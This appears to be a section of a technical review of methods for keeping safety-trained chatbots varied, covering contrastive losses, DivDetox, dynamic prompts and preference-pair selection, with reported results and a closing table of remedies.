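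In one printed example, which is only slight evidence, somebody says that colleagues have accused them of something they know nothing about. FlatGD and three other trained models all reply with some form of "I'm sorry", which is appropriate here. Only FlatGD asks about the incident, with "Did you tell your boss about it?" The other three ask about hobbies or the person's job.

FlatGD needs the same two reference models as the earlier loss and calculates gradients twice for every batch. It adds no computation when the chatbot runs.

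### Ranking replies by social behaviour

Das and Srihari use another contrastive loss, which ranks candidate replies. Some candidates are bad replies written by a separate model trained on objectionable answers, and others come from the chatbot being trained. Each candidate's score is its BLEU overlap with the human reply multiplied by a classifier's estimate that it is socially acceptable. For example, a candidate with an overlap of 0.4 and an acceptability of 0.2 scores 0.08, so it ranks below one with an overlap of 0.3 and an acceptability of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

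The loss then compares candidates two at a time. Let $s_+$ be the similarity between the model's internal representations of the conversation and of the better candidate, and $s_-$ the same for the worse one. The aim is to make $s_+$ exceed $s_-$ by at least a margin τ:

$$\max(0,\ s_- - s_+ + \tau)$$

With similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero when the gap grows to 0.2.

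This design could both reduce and increase variety. Ranking candidates by their overlap with a single human reply penalises good replies that are worded differently. But in the second stage of training, on casual conversation, the candidates also include replies to other conversations, which the model learns to rank low. This should discourage replies that would fit anywhere. To save time, the researchers left these candidates out of the first stage, on safety data, where stock replies are most likely.

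The paper contains no diversity measure. Its automatic scores cover perplexity, overlap with human replies and the classifier's safety labels. By those labels, 0.6% of the new model's replies in BST conversations needed human intervention, compared with 1.8% for DExperts, a method that uses two helper models to adjust word probabilities as the chatbot writes. Human judges preferred the new model to Prost overall, 30% to 23%, with the rest ties. Without the first stage and the contrastive loss, it lost, 20% to 54%.

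When the chatbot runs, it uses beam search to find several candidate replies and returns the one with the best combination of probability and acceptability, so it always gives the same reply to the same conversation.

### Varying the unsafe examples

Zhao and colleagues give the model a wide range of replies to avoid. Their method, DivDetox, works on general language models. It starts by asking the model to write harmful text in 11 categories, including hate, violent crime and invasion of privacy, and two safety detectors check the results. Each of the 500 training prompts then has seven toxic continuations and one safe one, which the same model wrote without harmful instructions.

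Leaving out some extra weights for especially toxic words and replies, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+\dots+e^{r_7}}, \qquad r_i = \beta\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{p_0(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $y_0$ is the safe continuation, $y_1$ to $y_7$ are the toxic ones, and $p_0$ is the original model. At the start every $r_i$ is 0, so the loss is log 8, or about 2.08. The loss falls as the toxic continuations become less likely relative to the safe one than they were under $p_0$. A further penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to those of $p_0$.

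DivDetox should reduce variety less than training on stock refusals does, because its safe examples are the model's own ordinary text. With DivDetox, the share of web-text prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 21.6% to 0.3% for Llama-3-8B. Variety among the toxic examples helped. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the most toxic continuation per prompt scored 9.6 on average with seven toxic examples and 15.3 with one.

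The method worked less well on openly harmful questions. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that takes the question into account, found at least one unsafe answer in five for 58.3% of these questions before training and 39.6% afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues measured diversity on the web-text prompts and report almost no change. For Llama-3-8B, distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 went from 0.94, 0.93 and 0.88 to 0.93, 0.94 and 0.88. But these scores almost certainly measure repetition within each continuation. The 25 continuations of a prompt contain up to 500 tokens in total, and 93% of the words in ordinary English text of that length would not be different, though they can be in a single continuation of 20 tokens. A model that repeated one such continuation 25 times would get the same score, so the results do not show whether the continuations of a prompt still differed from one another.

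Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model with DivDetox took only 84 seconds on two consumer graphics cards, not counting the time to generate the examples. However, DivDetox trains a model to avoid harmful text, so a chatbot will not learn how to answer a complaint from DivDetox alone.

### Training a prompt and leaving the model alone

Another way to preserve variety is to change as little of the model as possible. In *Prompting for a conversation*, Valvoda, Fang and Vandyke (2022) kept most of DialoGPT fixed and trained a prompt to go before the user's message. The prompt is made of vectors that need not correspond to real words. A soft prompt uses the same vectors for every message, while their dynamic prompt uses a small added network to generate vectors suited to each one.

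Each version was trained on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 everyday conversations. Diversity is the number of different replies divided by the total number of replies, and novelty is the share of replies that do not occur in the training data.

| Training method | Diversity | Novelty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Soft prompt | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Dynamic prompt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

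The dynamic prompt gave the most varied replies without losing overlap with human replies. Its advantage over the soft prompt fits the earlier point about specific replies, since the soft prompt adds the same instruction to every conversation. The fine-tuned models copied about a quarter of their replies from the training data. Long training may be part of the reason, since each run could make up to 300 passes through the data.

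By the same measure, the blended BlenderBot would score at most about 0.19 on complaints, so fine-tuning on DailyDialog caused a much smaller loss of variety. Valvoda and colleagues used no safety data, and their results do not show whether a dynamic prompt could prevent a collapse as severe as BlenderBot's. Their diversity measure would count two apologies as different even if only the last word changed.

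Training the prompt alone gave much worse results, so the researchers also trained the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, and kept the rest of the model frozen. Switching the safety prompt off in ordinary conversation would therefore require restoring the original embeddings too. This could be worth doing, because the model would then behave exactly as it did before safety training unless a classifier detected a complaint. However, the classifier would add a second network and would sometimes be wrong.

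### Options for current assistants

Preference training can also reduce variety, as it did in Olmo 3 Instruct. Developers can counter this by choosing the preference pairs carefully. For each prompt, the model writes perhaps 16 answers, and a program groups those that say the same thing. Among the answers that pass a quality threshold, the program picks one from the smallest group as the preferred answer, and it picks a common but poor answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs makes good, unusual answers more likely.

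On safety data, the program must check that a reply is safe before it checks whether the reply is rare. TEMP relies on unsafe replies being rare, and if they are, a program that favours rare replies will tend to pick unsafe ones. In the earlier example with 70 uncommon replies, choosing one of them at random would make an insult the preferred reply about 3% of the time.

Asking a model for several different answers requires no training and increased variety in the *NoveltyBench* experiments. A program could request five replies to a complaint, discard any that a classifier flags, and choose one of the rest at random. This generates about five times as much text, so the method may be more practical for drafting varied training targets. The experiments used harmless prompts, and variety may increase less for apologies than for riddles.

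When a model should not fully answer a request, it can give a safe partial answer instead of the usual refusal. If someone asks how to steal a neighbour's pet, the model can decline to help with the theft and explain whom to call about an animal that seems neglected. Such answers must address the particular request, so the model cannot use the same sentence every time. The explanation-only models in *Refuse without Refusal* provide some indirect support for this approach from safety data, but that result concerns over-refusal and does not show that the answers became more varied. Partial answers take more work to write than standard refusals, and longer answers have more room for harmful detail.

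### Where to start

The table gives a first remedy for each fault, chosen for low cost as well as for the evidence behind it.

| Observed fault | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search returns one apology to most complaints | Sample replies and reject any that a classifier flags | Unsafe replies across many samples per complaint |
| Sampled apologies still all say the same thing | Rewrite generic training replies to address the particular complaint | Whether readers can match replies to complaints |
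| The chatbot uses one template for everything unsafe | Replace it with several safe replies from similar conversations | Whether the rate of safe replies falls |
| Sampling brings back unsafe replies that the classifier misses | Train the model away from a wide range of unsafe examples | Variety across repeated answers to one prompt |
| An assistant words every refusal alike | Train on safe partial answers | Harmful detail in the longer answers |
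| Apologies appear in ordinary contexts | Add ordinary conversations that use the language of complaint | Apologies in similar conversations kept out of training |
| Ordinary replies cover fewer subjects than before | Add general data on the missing subjects | Variety in conversations from an unrelated dataset |
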